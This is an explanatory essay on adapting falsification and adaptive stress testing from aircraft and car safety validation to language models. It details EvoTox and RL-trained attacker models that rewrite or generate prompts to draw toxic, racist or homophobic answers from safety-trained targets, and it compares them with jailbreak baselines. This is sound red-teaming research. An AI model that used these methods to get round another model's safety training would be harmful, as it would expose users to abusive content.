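# Applying falsification and adaptive stress testing from cyber-physical systems to language models

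## How falsification and adaptive stress testing work on physical systems

Falsification and adaptive stress testing are methods for finding failures in systems too complicated to prove safe. Engineers developed them for cyber-physical systems, machines in which software controls something physical over time, such as aircraft, cars and planetary rovers. A computer simulates the system, often many thousands of times, and varies the surroundings between runs to try to cause a failure. Falsification stops once it finds any failure, while adaptive stress testing looks for the failure most likely to occur in real use. Researchers have since tried both on language models, where the input is text. How well they work there depends on assumptions that mostly hold for aircraft and cars but may not hold for text.

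Formal verification, the older alternative to black-box testing, uses a mathematical model of the system to prove either that no input makes it fail or that some input does. It has to account for every possible course of events, and Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, judged large neural networks generally too big for it. In black-box testing, the tester doesn't attempt a proof, but runs the system and examines its output without needing to know how it works inside.

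### The common model and the three tasks

Corso and colleagues fit many black-box methods into one framework. A system under test, such as the controller of an automated car, acts inside a simulated environment. A disturbance is anything the tester may vary in that environment, such as sensor noise, wind, or another car's path. Since the simulation runs over time, the tester chooses a sequence of disturbances, $\mathbf{x} = (x_1, \ldots, x_T)$, and the simulator $f$ turns it into a run $\mathbf{s} = f(\mathbf{x})$, a record of the environment's state at each step. A specification $\psi$ defines precisely what must or must not happen in the run, and a failure is a violation of that specification. A probability model $p(\mathbf{x})$ gives the likelihood of each disturbance sequence in real operation.

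*Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2023) uses a small example of this kind, in which a car approaches a pedestrian at a crosswalk. The disturbance at each step is six numbers: the errors in the car's sensor readings of the pedestrian's position and velocity along two axes, and the pedestrian's acceleration along the same axes. Without disturbances, the car stops and the pedestrian crosses safely. The tester looks for sequences of disturbances that end in a collision. Even in this small example, a 50-step run has 300 numbers to choose.

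Within this frame there are three tasks:

- Falsification: find any $\mathbf{x}$ for which $f(\mathbf{x})$ violates $\psi$.
- Most-likely failure analysis: among all such $\mathbf{x}$, find the one with the highest $p(\mathbf{x})$.
- Failure probability estimation: compute the chance that $f(\mathbf{x})$ violates $\psi$ when $\mathbf{x}$ comes from the distribution $p$.

The falsification community runs a yearly competition on the first task. Entrants look for starting conditions and time-varying inputs, within given constraints, that make a model violate a requirement (Ernst et al., 2021, *ARCH-COMP 2021*).

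The second task, finding the most likely failure, matters because finding just any failure is often too easy. An oncoming car can always swerve into the test car's lane at the last moment, and no controller could avoid the crash. A search for any failure may well return that one, and an engineer learns little from it. The third task, estimating the probability of failure, matters for certification because regulators want a number. It is hard because failures in a mature system are so rare that plain random sampling needs an enormous number of runs to find a handful of them. Importance sampling needs fewer runs because it draws from a proposal distribution under which failures are common, then reweights the results. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, point out that a tester who manages the third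 task also achieves the other two, since the estimate requires a collection of failures and the most likely one is easy to pick out.

### Signal temporal logic and robustness

A search for failures needs a number to optimize, and a requirement like "keep a safe distance" is too vague to provide one. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. Its smallest unit is the predicate, a condition of the form $h(s_t) \ge 0$ on the state at one moment. For example, "the gap is at least 2 metres" becomes $d_t - 2 \ge 0$, where $d_t$ is the gap in metres. Predicates can be combined with "not" and "and", and two operators cover time: "always" (the condition holds at every step) and "eventually" (it holds at some step). Either can be limited to a time window. Corso and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that must come within 10 feet of its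 goal at some point in the next 100 seconds, which uses "eventually". In their second example, two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time. This requirement joins the two distance conditions with "and", negates the result with "not", and applies "always" to the whole.

A run either satisfies such a formula or violates it. Robustness replaces that yes or no with a number, positive for satisfaction and negative for violation, whose size is the margin. One computes it from the inside of the formula outwards. In the discrete-time version that Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) set out in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, the rules for the operators above come to this:

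- a predicate $h(s_t) \ge 0$ has the value $h(s_t)$;
- "not $\varphi$" has minus the value of $\varphi$;
- "$\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$" has the smaller of the two values;
- "always $\varphi$" has the minimum of $\varphi$'s values over the time window;
- "eventually $\varphi$" has the maximum over the window.

Requirements joined by "and" take the lowest of their individual scores, because the whole fails if any one of them fails. "Always" also takes the minimum, since it requires the condition to hold at every moment. "Eventually" takes the maximum, since the condition has to hold at only one moment.

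Suppose the distance to the car ahead must always be above 2 metres, and in one run it is 6.0, then 4.5, then 2.4 metres. The predicate's values are 4.0, 2.5 and 0.4, and the robustness of the run is the minimum, 0.4. A search then changes the disturbances a little, perhaps making the car ahead brake earlier, and runs the simulator again. If the closest distance is now 2.1 metres, robustness has dropped to 0.1, so the change helped. If a further change brings the closest distance to 1.7 metres, robustness is −0.3 and the search has found a failure. Simulated annealing, one of the standard algorithms, works almost exactly like this, except that it sometimes keeps a change that raises robustness, so that it does not get stuck where no small change lowers it.

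Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, proved that if a run has nonzero robustness $\varepsilon$, every run at a distance of less than $|\varepsilon|$ from it gets the same verdict. The distance between two runs is the largest gap between them at any moment. In the example, the margin is 0.4, so any run whose distances differ from 6.0, 4.5 and 2.4 by less than 0.4 at each step also satisfies the requirement. Similarly, every run within 0.3 metres of the failing one fails too. When the robustness is exactly zero, the verdict could be pass or fail.

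This guarantee applies only to nearby runs. To conclude that a slightly different gust of wind is harmless, the engineer also has to know that it produces only a slightly different run. The guarantee also depends on how each predicate is scaled. Fainekos and Pappas define a predicate's value as the distance to the boundary of the allowed region, whereas STL in general accepts any function $h$. If the predicate were written as $2(d_t - 2) \ge 0$, the run would score 0.8, but a change of just over 0.4 metres could still make it violate the requirement. The positive sign would correctly show that the original run met the requirement, but the score would overstate the margin.

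The computed margin can also be smaller than the true one, which errs on the side of caution. Fainekos and Pappas give the example of a signal that stays at 0 and must always lie either between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. Together the intervals cover everything from −2 to 2, so the true margin is 2, but the rules give 1, the distance from 0 to the nearest edge of either interval. The computed margin is exact for a satisfied formula built only from "and" and "always", such as the 2-metre rule.

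Robustness can be hard to search on even when it is correct. In the aircraft requirement, for example, its value at each moment is the larger of the horizontal separation minus 500 feet and the vertical separation minus 100 feet. If two aircraft are 900 feet apart horizontally and 300 feet apart vertically, these numbers are 400 and 200, so the value is 400. A disturbance that halves the vertical separation puts the aircraft in more danger but leaves the value at 400, so the search registers no progress. Corso and colleagues list this dominance by the quantity with the larger scale as a known problem, along with the kinks that minima and maxima put into the function. They describe repairs such as rescaling the quantities or smoothing the function.

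### Adaptive stress testing

Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2015) introduced adaptive stress testing (AST) in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*. The fuller treatment came from Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*. They recast the search as reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an algorithm tries actions, receives rewards and learns to choose actions that bring a higher total. Here the actions are disturbances. The algorithm plays the part of a hostile environment, and its reward is

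$$R(s,x)=\begin{cases}R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure}\\ -d & \text{if the run ends without a failure}\\ \log p(x\mid s) & \text{at every step before the end}\end{cases}$$

$R_E$ is a fixed bonus. The miss distance $d$ is a measure, chosen by the tester, of how close the run came to failure, so a run that ends further from failure receives a larger penalty. The third line penalises each disturbance according to how improbable it is. It uses log-probabilities because reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards, while the probability of the whole sequence is a product, and taking logarithms turns that product into a sum. The failing run with the highest total reward is therefore the most likely failing run.

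Suppose two sequences both end in failure, one with a total log-probability of −12 and the other with −30, and the bonus is 100. Either sequence would be enough for falsification, but their totals are 88 and 70. Because the bonus is the same for both, the difference of 18 is the difference in log-probability, so the first failure is $e^{18}$, or about 66 million, times as likely as the second.

The bonus still has to be large enough that failures score higher than harmless runs. Suppose a harmless run has a log-probability of −5 and misses failure by 3 units, for a total of −8. With no bonus, the better of the two failures totals −12, so the harmless run scores higher. With a bonus of 100, that failure totals 88. Lee and colleagues therefore want a wide gap between bonus and penalty, so that the algorithm first finds a failure and only then works on making it more probable. The severity of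 the failure doesn't affect the reward, so a glancing collision and a head-on one earn the same bonus. A search that minimises robustness, by contrast, can keep lowering robustness after it falls below zero.

Adaptive stress testing can use different learning algorithms. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to pick the disturbances, found likelier failures than tree search and did so more efficiently. With either algorithm, each search tends to settle on one failure. Delecki and colleagues consider this the main drawback of this whole family of methods, because an engineer who wants to know all the ways a system can fail gets only the most extreme or the most likely one.

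### A collision avoidance system under stress

Lee and colleagues built AST to test ACAS X, then a prototype and now the standard chosen to replace the existing collision avoidance system, TCAS, on large aircraft. ACAS X tracks nearby traffic and issues advisories to climb, descend or hold when there is a risk of collision. The failure they searched for was a near mid-air collision, meaning that two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

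The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied the prototype as a compiled program whose internal state outsiders could not read or set. Lee and colleagues therefore had their algorithm choose random seeds, the numbers that start a computer's random number generator, instead of disturbances. The same seeds always reproduce the same encounter, so the algorithm could return to any earlier point by replaying the seeds that had led there. It stored the seed sequences in a tree. On each pass, it followed a path down the tree, preferring branches with high rewards so far but giving some weight to those it had seldom tried. It then added a new seed at the end of the path, completed the encounter at random, and used the result to update its estimates along the path.

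Each search began from one starting arrangement of two aircraft, drawn from a statistical model of radar data covering the whole national airspace. The algorithm could then vary the pilots' own flying, but the simulated pilots obeyed every instruction perfectly, after a delay of five seconds for the first and three for any later one. The miss distance was the distance between the aircraft at their closest. Each search was limited to 2,000 simulated encounters of up to 50 steps each.

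Of 100 searches with two aircraft, 18 found a near mid-air collision, as did 25 of 100 searches with three aircraft converging on a common point. In a separate two-aircraft comparison on a laptop, plain random simulation found none in the same computing time as the search.

The 18% is not an estimate of risk, because the starting arrangements were already likely to lead to trouble and an algorithm was steering both aircraft toward a near mid-air collision. Lee and colleagues cite results from nearly six million ordinary simulated encounters, in which a later prototype had a near mid-air collision rate of about 1.7 in 10,000, compared with 2.2 in 10,000 for TCAS.

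The study's value lies more in the particular failures it found. In several, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the pilot's five-second delay, so an instruction to climb that was sensible when issued sent the aircraft that was now lower up into the other. Some failures required a pilot to turn unusually hard or to fly against the instruction before complying, and Lee and colleagues dismissed these as very rare in operation. Another failure involved three aircraft. Aircraft coordinate in pairs over which climbs and which descends, so with three of them, every aircraft could receive conflicting messages. In this failure, all three then got the same instruction and closed on each other without gaining any vertical separation. Its probability density was $5.8 \times 10^{-7}$, against $1.0 \times 10^{-16}$ for a failure in which one aircraft was squeezed between two others. These densities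 give only a rough ranking, but the difference is large. The developers already knew of the coordination fault and were working on it.

Lee and colleagues also ran the two systems on the same seeds and rewarded the algorithm for making one fail when the other did not. They searched 2,700 starting arrangements and kept the ten best paths from each. Only ACAS X failed on 28 of these paths, which came from 10 arrangements, and only TCAS failed on 39, which came from 22. Like the ordinary simulations, these results favor ACAS X, but they also show designers the specific encounters in which it does worse, often because it alerts later.

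### What the methods assume

The search needs a score that distinguishes near misses from safe runs. If no miss distance is available, the tester can substitute a large constant penalty. AST still runs, but every harmless run then gets the same penalty however close it came to failure, so the score no longer guides the search. Lee and colleagues say that a suitable distance can greatly speed up the search. Moss and colleagues worked on the harder case of a neural network with only two outcomes, detecting a runway in an image or missing it. They could not use several established methods, because those methods narrow the search by tightening a threshold on a real-valued output. Instead, they fitted a statistical model to the tests so far and used it to predict the chance of failure at untested points.

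Such predictions carry over from one test to the next only if similar inputs tend to give similar results, so the tester needs a way to measure distance between inputs, and preferably few dimensions. The runway detector's two dimensions were the angle of the approach and the distance to the runway. Delecki and colleagues write that earlier attempts to sample the whole distribution of failures worked only in low-dimensional spaces, and that sampling without gradients (information on which way to change each input) gets harder as dimensions increase. Some methods depend less on distance. The tree search on ACAS X used random seeds, which have no meaningful order, so it relied on the miss distance at the end of each encounter and on being able to replay the encounter's steps.

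Identifying the most likely failure requires a known distribution of disturbances. For aircraft, this can come from radar records. Elsewhere it may be a matter of expert judgement. Delecki and colleagues, for example, chose the spread of their pedestrian's movements to reflect small sensor noise and a person unlikely to change speed much while crossing. Errors in the distribution distort the estimated likelihood of failures. The ACAS X simulator left out the early traffic warnings that real pilots receive, so it overestimated the probability of sudden manoeuvres into another aircraft's path, and Lee and colleagues had to correct for this by hand when they interpreted the results.

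The simulator must take little compute per run, and for many methods it must also be repeatable. The two-aircraft searches alone took 200,000 simulated encounters. Tree search over seeds fails if the same seeds can lead to different encounters, as do most path-planning methods. Ordinary reinforcement learning tolerates some uncontrolled randomness but then needs more runs.

Finally, the set of failures has to stay fixed during the search. The thresholds of 500 feet and 100 feet don't change between encounters, and a program can check them by subtraction. People still have to decide where to draw the boundary, which isn't always easy. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, for example, lists a tighter definition of the events of interest as future work.

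### The same quantities for language models

When the system under test is a language model, the target model, the disturbance is usually a prompt, the text that someone gives it. A model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far, and the probability of a whole text is the product

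$$p(w_1, \ldots, w_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(w_i \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1}).$$

The log of the probability that a language model assigns to a text is a sum over tokens, which has the same form as the sum in the AST reward. This is much of the reason the idea of a "most likely failure" seemed to transfer to text.

The probability of a text shrinks with every token, so even ordinary long texts have tiny probabilities. Perplexity removes the effect of length by taking the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A low value means that the text is typical for the model that computed it. If a model gives each token a probability of one half, a text of four tokens and a text of forty both have a perplexity of 2, but their probabilities are one in 16 and about one in a trillion. A search for low perplexity can therefore find different texts than a search for high probability.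 Another model may also give the same text quite a different perplexity.

A language model writes by sampling one token at a time from a probability distribution. The sampling temperature controls how random this choice is. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, lower temperatures shift probability toward the likely tokens, and near 0 the model nearly always picks the most likely one. At any temperature well above 0, the same prompt can produce a harmless answer once and a harmful one the next time.

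Testers usually use a judge, which is a classifier or a second language model, to rate whether an output is a failure, because a program can't determine by subtraction whether an answer is harmful. The attack success rate is the share of test prompts whose outputs the judge counts as failures. If the judge flags 140 outputs from 1,000 prompts, the rate is 14%. Like the 18 searches in 100 on ACAS X, this figure depends on how the tester chose the tests. It is a failure probability only when the prompts come from a stated distribution of the prompts that the model will actually receive.

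## EvoTox: evolutionary search guided by a toxicity score

A falsification search on a car changes numbers, such as the moment when the car ahead brakes, and keeps the changes that lower robustness. *How Toxic Can You Get?* (Corbo, Bancale and colleagues, 2025) introduces EvoTox, a similar search for prompts that make a language model's answers toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. EvoTox uses an attacker model to rewrite prompts instead of making small numerical changes, and it tries to raise a toxicity score instead of lowering robustness.

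### The algorithm

EvoTox is an evolutionary algorithm, a search that makes varied copies of a candidate, scores them and keeps the best. It holds only one prompt at a time:

1. Draw a seed prompt from HarmfulQA, a set of about 1,900 questions that could provoke harmful answers.
2. Have the attacker model rewrite the prompt five times. Each request asks for a natural sentence, close in meaning to the original, that is more likely to draw out one kind of toxic answer: homophobic, insulting, racist, sexist or generally toxic.
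3. Send each rewriting to the target model in a fresh conversation and collect one answer.
4. Score each answer with Perspective API, a classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit. It returns a number from 0 to 1 for each of six categories, such as insult, threat and profanity, and EvoTox takes the highest.
5. If the best rewriting scores at least as high as the current prompt, it becomes the current prompt. Otherwise the current prompt stays.
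6. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.

A tester can also stop the search once the score passes a chosen threshold. Passing the threshold then counts as a failure, and the search is falsification in the strict sense. Corbo and colleagues used a fixed budget and no threshold in their experiments, so EvoTox looked for the highest score it could reach.

Unlike simulated annealing, EvoTox never accepts a change that lowers the toxicity score. It relies on the variety of the five rewritings to escape local optima.

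### Two short runs with invented scores

The scores below are invented. In run A the answer to the seed prompt scores 0.12, and in run B it scores 0.02.

| Generation | Run A: five rewritings | Run A: kept | Run B: five rewritings | Run B: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09, 0.21, 0.15, 0.04, 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.18, 0.26, 0.33, 0.07, 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.02, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.01 | 0.03 |
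| 3 | 0.30, 0.12, 0.25, 0.29, 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.01, 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.22, 0.41, 0.36, 0.15, 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.02, 0.01, 0.04, 0.02, 0.03 | 0.04 |

The toxicity score rises in run A. In generation 3, no rewriting scores higher than the current prompt, so the search keeps that prompt and tries five more rewritings, one of which scores 0.41.

In run B the target model politely refuses every time. One refusal scores 0.03 and another 0.02 because their wording differs, and the difference doesn't measure how close the model was to a toxic answer. One prompt might be a single word away from success and another hopeless, but their scores would look the same. The search still picks the highest-scoring prompt in each generation, but the choice is close to random. Any progress has to come from the attacker model, which keeps steering prompts toward toxic content whatever the scores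 are.

Chance also affects run A because the target model samples its answers, so the prompt that scored 0.33 might score 0.15 on a second try. Five rewritings in each of ten generations use all 50 tests in the budget, leaving none for rerunning a kept prompt. A prompt that scored high by chance can therefore be kept over better ones. The tree search on ACAS X did not have this problem because it could replay any encounter exactly.

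### The variants

In the plain version, the attacker model receives a few worked examples of rewriting, followed by the prompt to rewrite. Informed search adds the current prompt's score to the request, which may help the attacker model infer which kinds of change work on this target. A further option, stateful search, also includes the last five steps of the run.

The last option alters the score. Preliminary runs levelled off at an average toxicity of 0.35, so Corbo and colleagues halved every score above that value to drive the search away from prompts it had already found to be good. They call this "gaslighting". In run A, the answer that scored 0.41 would count as 0.205 and lose to the current prompt at 0.33. To replace that prompt, a new answer would have to score between 0.33 and 0.35, or at least 0.66. The halved score therefore no longer ranks answers by toxicity. Robustness altered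 in the same way would lose its meaning as a margin.

### The experiment

The target models were Mistral (7 billion parameters), Llama 3 (8 billion), Vicuna (13 billion) and DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion), all with safety training. Corbo and colleagues paired each with up to three attacker models: itself, Vicuna, and a version of Vicuna without safety training. They ran every method 100 times on each of the 11 pairings.

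The experimenters compared EvoTox with five baselines under the same budget of 50 tests. Random search drew questions from HarmfulQA without rewriting them. Two baselines drew from AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct, which are collections of harmful requests. The fourth used 80 templates for jailbreaks, which are prompts that people write to get around a model's safety training. The last was AutoDAN, an evolutionary method that makes jailbreaks using the target model's token probabilities. AutoDAN could not run on DeepSeek-V3 because the experimenters treated that model as a black box.

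Every version of EvoTox reached significantly higher toxicity than every baseline. The effect size was always above 0.9, and went up to 1.0 against random search and 0.99 against jailbreaks. It is the chance that a randomly chosen EvoTox run scores higher than a randomly chosen baseline run, with ties counting half, so 0.5 would mean no difference. It measures how reliably EvoTox scored higher, but not by how much. With a plateau of 0.35, a typical run ended well below the top of the scale. Jailbreak templates sometimes reached higher peaks, though their average was much lower.

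The comparison also favours EvoTox because it scores toxic language, whereas jailbreaks aim to make a model comply with a harmful request. A model can explain how to break into a network in courteous language. AutoDAN had the lowest refusal rate of all the methods, but its answers scored much lower for toxicity. EvoTox is better at producing toxic language, which is what it searches for, but this result doesn't extend to harmful answers in general.

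Telling the attacker model the score made little difference. The plain version, informed search, and informed search with halved scores differed significantly in only one of 33 pairwise comparisons. The single highest score came from the plain version in one of the 11 pairings, from informed search in four, and from informed search with halved scores in six, and each of these peaks is the best of 100 runs. Adding the history of the run made results significantly worse in ten of the 11 pairings, perhaps because the longer request distracted the attacker model. The choice of attacker model mattered more. Vicuna without safety training did better than a target model testing itself.

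EvoTox added a modest amount of running time compared with the baselines: 22% on Mistral, 27% on Llama 3 and 35% on Vicuna. The target model took about 10 seconds to answer, the classifier took about 0.1 seconds to score the answer, and rewriting the prompt usually took a time between the two.

### What people thought of the prompts and answers

Corbo and colleagues asked 81 people to compare pairs of prompts for fluency, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0.5 means "slightly more fluent". EvoTox's prompts averaged 0.50 against jailbreak templates and 0.13 against AutoDAN. They averaged −0.14 against the original HarmfulQA questions, so rewriting made them slightly less fluent. The raters agreed only slightly on all three comparisons, and the advantage over AutoDAN is too small to rely on.

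A second study tested the toxicity score against human opinion. Thirty psychologists and psychotherapists rated answers from 1 (not toxic) to 5 (extremely toxic). The answers to 30 randomly drawn prompts from the last generation averaged 4.5, compared with 1.6 for the answers to their seeds. This is the best evidence that EvoTox works, because the ratings did not come from the classifier that guided the search. All the raters were Western European, and their agreement was moderate.

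The ratings also suggest that runs like run B were uncommon. Even if every other answer had received a 5, at most about four of the 30 could have received a 1 without pulling the average below 4.5. But every run began with a question that was already provocative, so the study doesn't show how often the search would stall if it started from ordinary prompts.

### Whether the score guides the search

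EvoTox starts with mostly harmless answers and ends with toxic ones, but it is less clear that the toxicity score causes the change. The attacker model is instructed to make each prompt more provocative, and ten rounds of that could raise toxicity even if the search selected prompts at random. Corbo and colleagues did not test random selection. They also did not compare EvoTox with taking the best of 50 separate rewritings of the seed, which would show whether improving prompts step by step works better. Comparing EvoTox with random search doesn't answer either question, because random search does no rewriting.

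*ToxSearch* (Shelar and Desell, 2025), a successor that also uses Perspective API, provides some evidence that selection matters. It tested 12 ways of altering or combining prompts on Llama 3.1 8B, from swapping in a synonym to translating a prompt into Hindi and back. On average, every one lowered toxicity, most by 0.06 to 0.08, so the gains came from keeping the variants that scored higher. Part of the average drop is probably regression to the mean, since a prompt often becomes a parent because its one scored answer happened to come out high.

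Shelar and Desell also tried a form of informed search that shows the attacker model the ten most toxic prompts so far, with their scores. It produced top-tier prompts more often than any other method, in about 8% of attempts, but 44% of its attempts were invalid, many because the attacker model refused. Its average drop of 0.18, the worst of the 12, isn't directly comparable with the others because Shelar and Desell measured it from the best of the ten prompts rather than from an ordinary parent.

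The same work shows how a flat score hinders the search. Early versions with a fixed population size soon settled on a single topic and found no toxic answers. Even in the final version, safety training kept so many scores low that they "diluted the search process", so Shelar and Desell discarded the weaker prompts to keep the search moving. The 437 best prompts from ten runs averaged 0.34, close to EvoTox's plateau.

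Later versions maintain several groups of dissimilar prompts at once, so that one successful topic can't crowd out the rest. Shelar (2026), in *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation*, reported a peak toxicity score of 0.73 with separate groups and 0.47 without. But Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Distributed Quality-Diversity Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models*, ran each version seven times with about 1,000 evaluations per run and found no significant difference in peak toxicity.

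These versions also multiply the score of a refusal by 0.85, and *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) still does. This penalty can't help a search that is stuck getting only refusals, because it shrinks all the scores by the same proportion and leaves their order unchanged.

*STELLAR* (Sorokin and Vasilev, 2026) describes each prompt by a fixed list of features covering its style, its content and any deliberate errors, and uses an evolutionary algorithm to vary them. The features work much like the adjustable numbers of a car simulation, and the method exposed 2.5 times as many failures as existing methods on average. The search still needs a graded score, because a bare pass or fail leaves it nothing to optimize, so *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) has a language model judge give a continuous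 score during the search. A judge can always be told to return a number between 0 and 1, but that number may not be a valid substitute for robustness.

There are specific reasons to doubt Perspective API's score. Corbo and colleagues interpret it as a level of confidence that a text is toxic. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the tool and concluded that the score does not correspond to how severe a text's toxicity is, how common such texts are, or how much human annotators agree. At best, it gives the classifier's confidence assuming that half of all texts are toxic. The classifier also reads only the first 501 characters, so the search cannot detect toxicity that appears later in an answer.

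In EvoTox, rewritings aimed at racist or homophobic answers were selected most often, up to about 32% and 30% of the time, compared with 20% for an even split among the five kinds. Corbo and colleagues take this to mean that racism and homophobia are the models' most common weaknesses. Some of the difference may instead come from the classifier giving higher scores to any text about the groups these answers target. In Jigsaw's own early tests, harmless sentences scored as toxic merely for saying that the speaker was gay.

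Nobody will be able to check with the original tool after December 31, 2026, when the service ends, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw also retrained the classifier without announcing every change.

### How likely the prompts are

EvoTox scores a prompt only by how toxic the answer is, so it does not favor likely failures as adaptive stress testing does. Two prompts that draw equally toxic answers get the same score, even if one is a common question and the other is something no user would type.

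Corbo and colleagues measured perplexity only after the search had finished, using a simple model trained on English novels that predicts each word from the previous four. EvoTox's prompts scored close to the HarmfulQA questions and significantly lower than AdvBench, the jailbreak templates and AutoDAN. This supports the claim that they read like ordinary English. But it is very weak evidence of how often users would send them, because predictions from four words of context don't measure whether a whole request is plausible. The similarity to HarmfulQA doesn't show that the prompts are common either, since its questions were chosen for their potential to cause harm. To search for the most likely failures, EvoTox would need to include a probability model of real prompts in its score.

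## Attack generators trained by reinforcement learning, from 2022 to GPT-Red

EvoTox improves one prompt at a time without training the attacker model. Other methods train the attacker so that more of its prompts make the target model fail. They use reinforcement learning, as adaptive stress testing (AST) does, and many also penalise the attacker for writing text that an ordinary language model would be unlikely to write. In theory, this penalty makes the training a search weighted toward likely failures, but trained attackers tend to settle on a few prompts. Much of the work since 2022 has tried to prevent this.

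### The training loop

One round of training has four steps:

1. The attacker model receives an instruction, for example to write a question that draws out an offensive reply, and writes a prompt.
2. The target model answers the prompt.
3. A judge scores the answer.
4. A learning algorithm adjusts the attacker so that prompts with good scores become more probable and prompts with bad scores less probable.

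After many rounds, a tester can draw as many new prompts from the attacker as needed. Developers call this automated red teaming, red teaming being the practice of testing a system by attacking it. Its parts correspond closely to those of AST:

| | AST on aircraft | Attack generator |
|---|---|---|
| State | The encounter so far | The instruction and the tokens written so far |
| Action | The next disturbance | The next token |
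| Reward at the end | A bonus for failure, or minus the miss distance | The judge's score |
| Reward at each step | Log-probability of the disturbance | A penalty for departing from a reference model |

In a simulated encounter, the aircraft move after every disturbance, so the algorithm can react to what they do. The target model responds only after the prompt is complete, so an attacker that writes a single prompt chooses all of its tokens before it gets any response. In a conversation of several turns, the attacker can react to the model's responses, but only between turns.

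### Why the penalty favours likely failures

Let $\pi(x)$ be the probability that the attacker writes prompt $x$, $r(x)$ the score that the prompt earns, and $p_0(x)$ its probability under a reference model, usually the attacker before this training. The training maximises

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)]-\beta\,D(\pi\,\|\,p_0),\qquad D(\pi\,\|\,p_0)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(x)}{p_0(x)}\right].$$

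$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the attacker and the reference model write with the same probabilities, and it grows as the attacker favours text that the reference model finds improbable. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible attacker is

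$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, put both terms of the objective under one expectation:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\big[r(x)+\beta\log p_0(x)-\beta\log\pi(x)\big]=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The term $\beta\log Z$ does not depend on the attacker, and a divergence is never negative, so $J$ is largest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

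Now suppose the score is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The formula multiplies the probability of every failing prompt by $e^{1/\beta}$ and then rescales everything. If failures have total probability $q$ under the reference model, their share under the best attacker is

$$\frac{q\,e^{1/\beta}}{q\,e^{1/\beta}+1-q}.$$

If $q=0.0001$, one prompt in 10,000 causes a failure. At $\beta=0.1$ the multiplier is $e^{10}$, or about 22,026, so the failures have a total weight of 2.2 and the harmless prompts 0.9999. The attacker then causes a failure about 69% of the time. This rate falls to 1.5% at $\beta=0.2$ and rises above 99.99% at $\beta=0.05$. As $\beta$ shrinks, the best attacker's distribution approaches $p_0$ restricted to failures, so a failure twice as likely as another under the reference model also appears twice as often among the attacks.

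Dividing the objective by $\beta$ gives a form close to AST, in which the attacker maximises the average of $r(x)/\beta+\log p_0(x)-\log\pi(x)$. The first two terms are the AST reward with a failure bonus of $1/\beta$ and no miss distance, so $\beta=0.1$ corresponds to a bonus of 10. The last term rewards the attacker for spreading its probability over many prompts. Without it, and with a large enough bonus, the best policy always produces the single most likely failure, as in AST.

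The result assumes that a prompt either always causes a failure or never does. When the target model samples its answers, $r(x)$ is an average over answers, so a prompt that fails half the time gets 0.5. At $\beta=0.1$, a prompt that always fails then gets about 148 ($e^{5}$) times the extra weight of one that fails half the time. At $\beta=0.05$, the ratio is about 22,000. A small $\beta$ therefore favours the most reliable failures over the most likely ones, unless the target's answers are nearly deterministic. A graded score has a similar effect because the most severe failures outweigh the common ones.

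### Why attackers collapse onto a few prompts

If the reward is pass or fail with no penalty, an attacker that keeps repeating one successful prompt gets the same reward as one that finds thousands. Because the reward doesn't favor spreading probability across prompts, training tends to concentrate it on whatever succeeded first. Researchers call this mode collapse. Korbak and colleagues point out that better exploration would not fix it, because even a perfect search would end with all the probability on the highest-scoring prompts.

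The divergence penalty changes the optimum but only mildly discourages collapse. Suppose an attacker samples from the optimal distribution $\pi^*$ restricted to a set of prompts that holds 1% of the probability. Its divergence from $\pi^*$ is $\log 100$, or about 4.6, so its objective is $4.6\beta$ below the optimum. At $\beta=0.05$ that loss is 0.23, compared with a reward of 1 for a successful attack. A smaller $\beta$ makes the loss smaller. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the problem to the direction of the divergence, which the usual algorithms average over the attacker's own output, so the prompts it misses hardly count. Averaging over $\pi^*$ instead would penalise every prompt the attacker misses, but it requires samples from $\pi^*$, which the training is supposed to produce.

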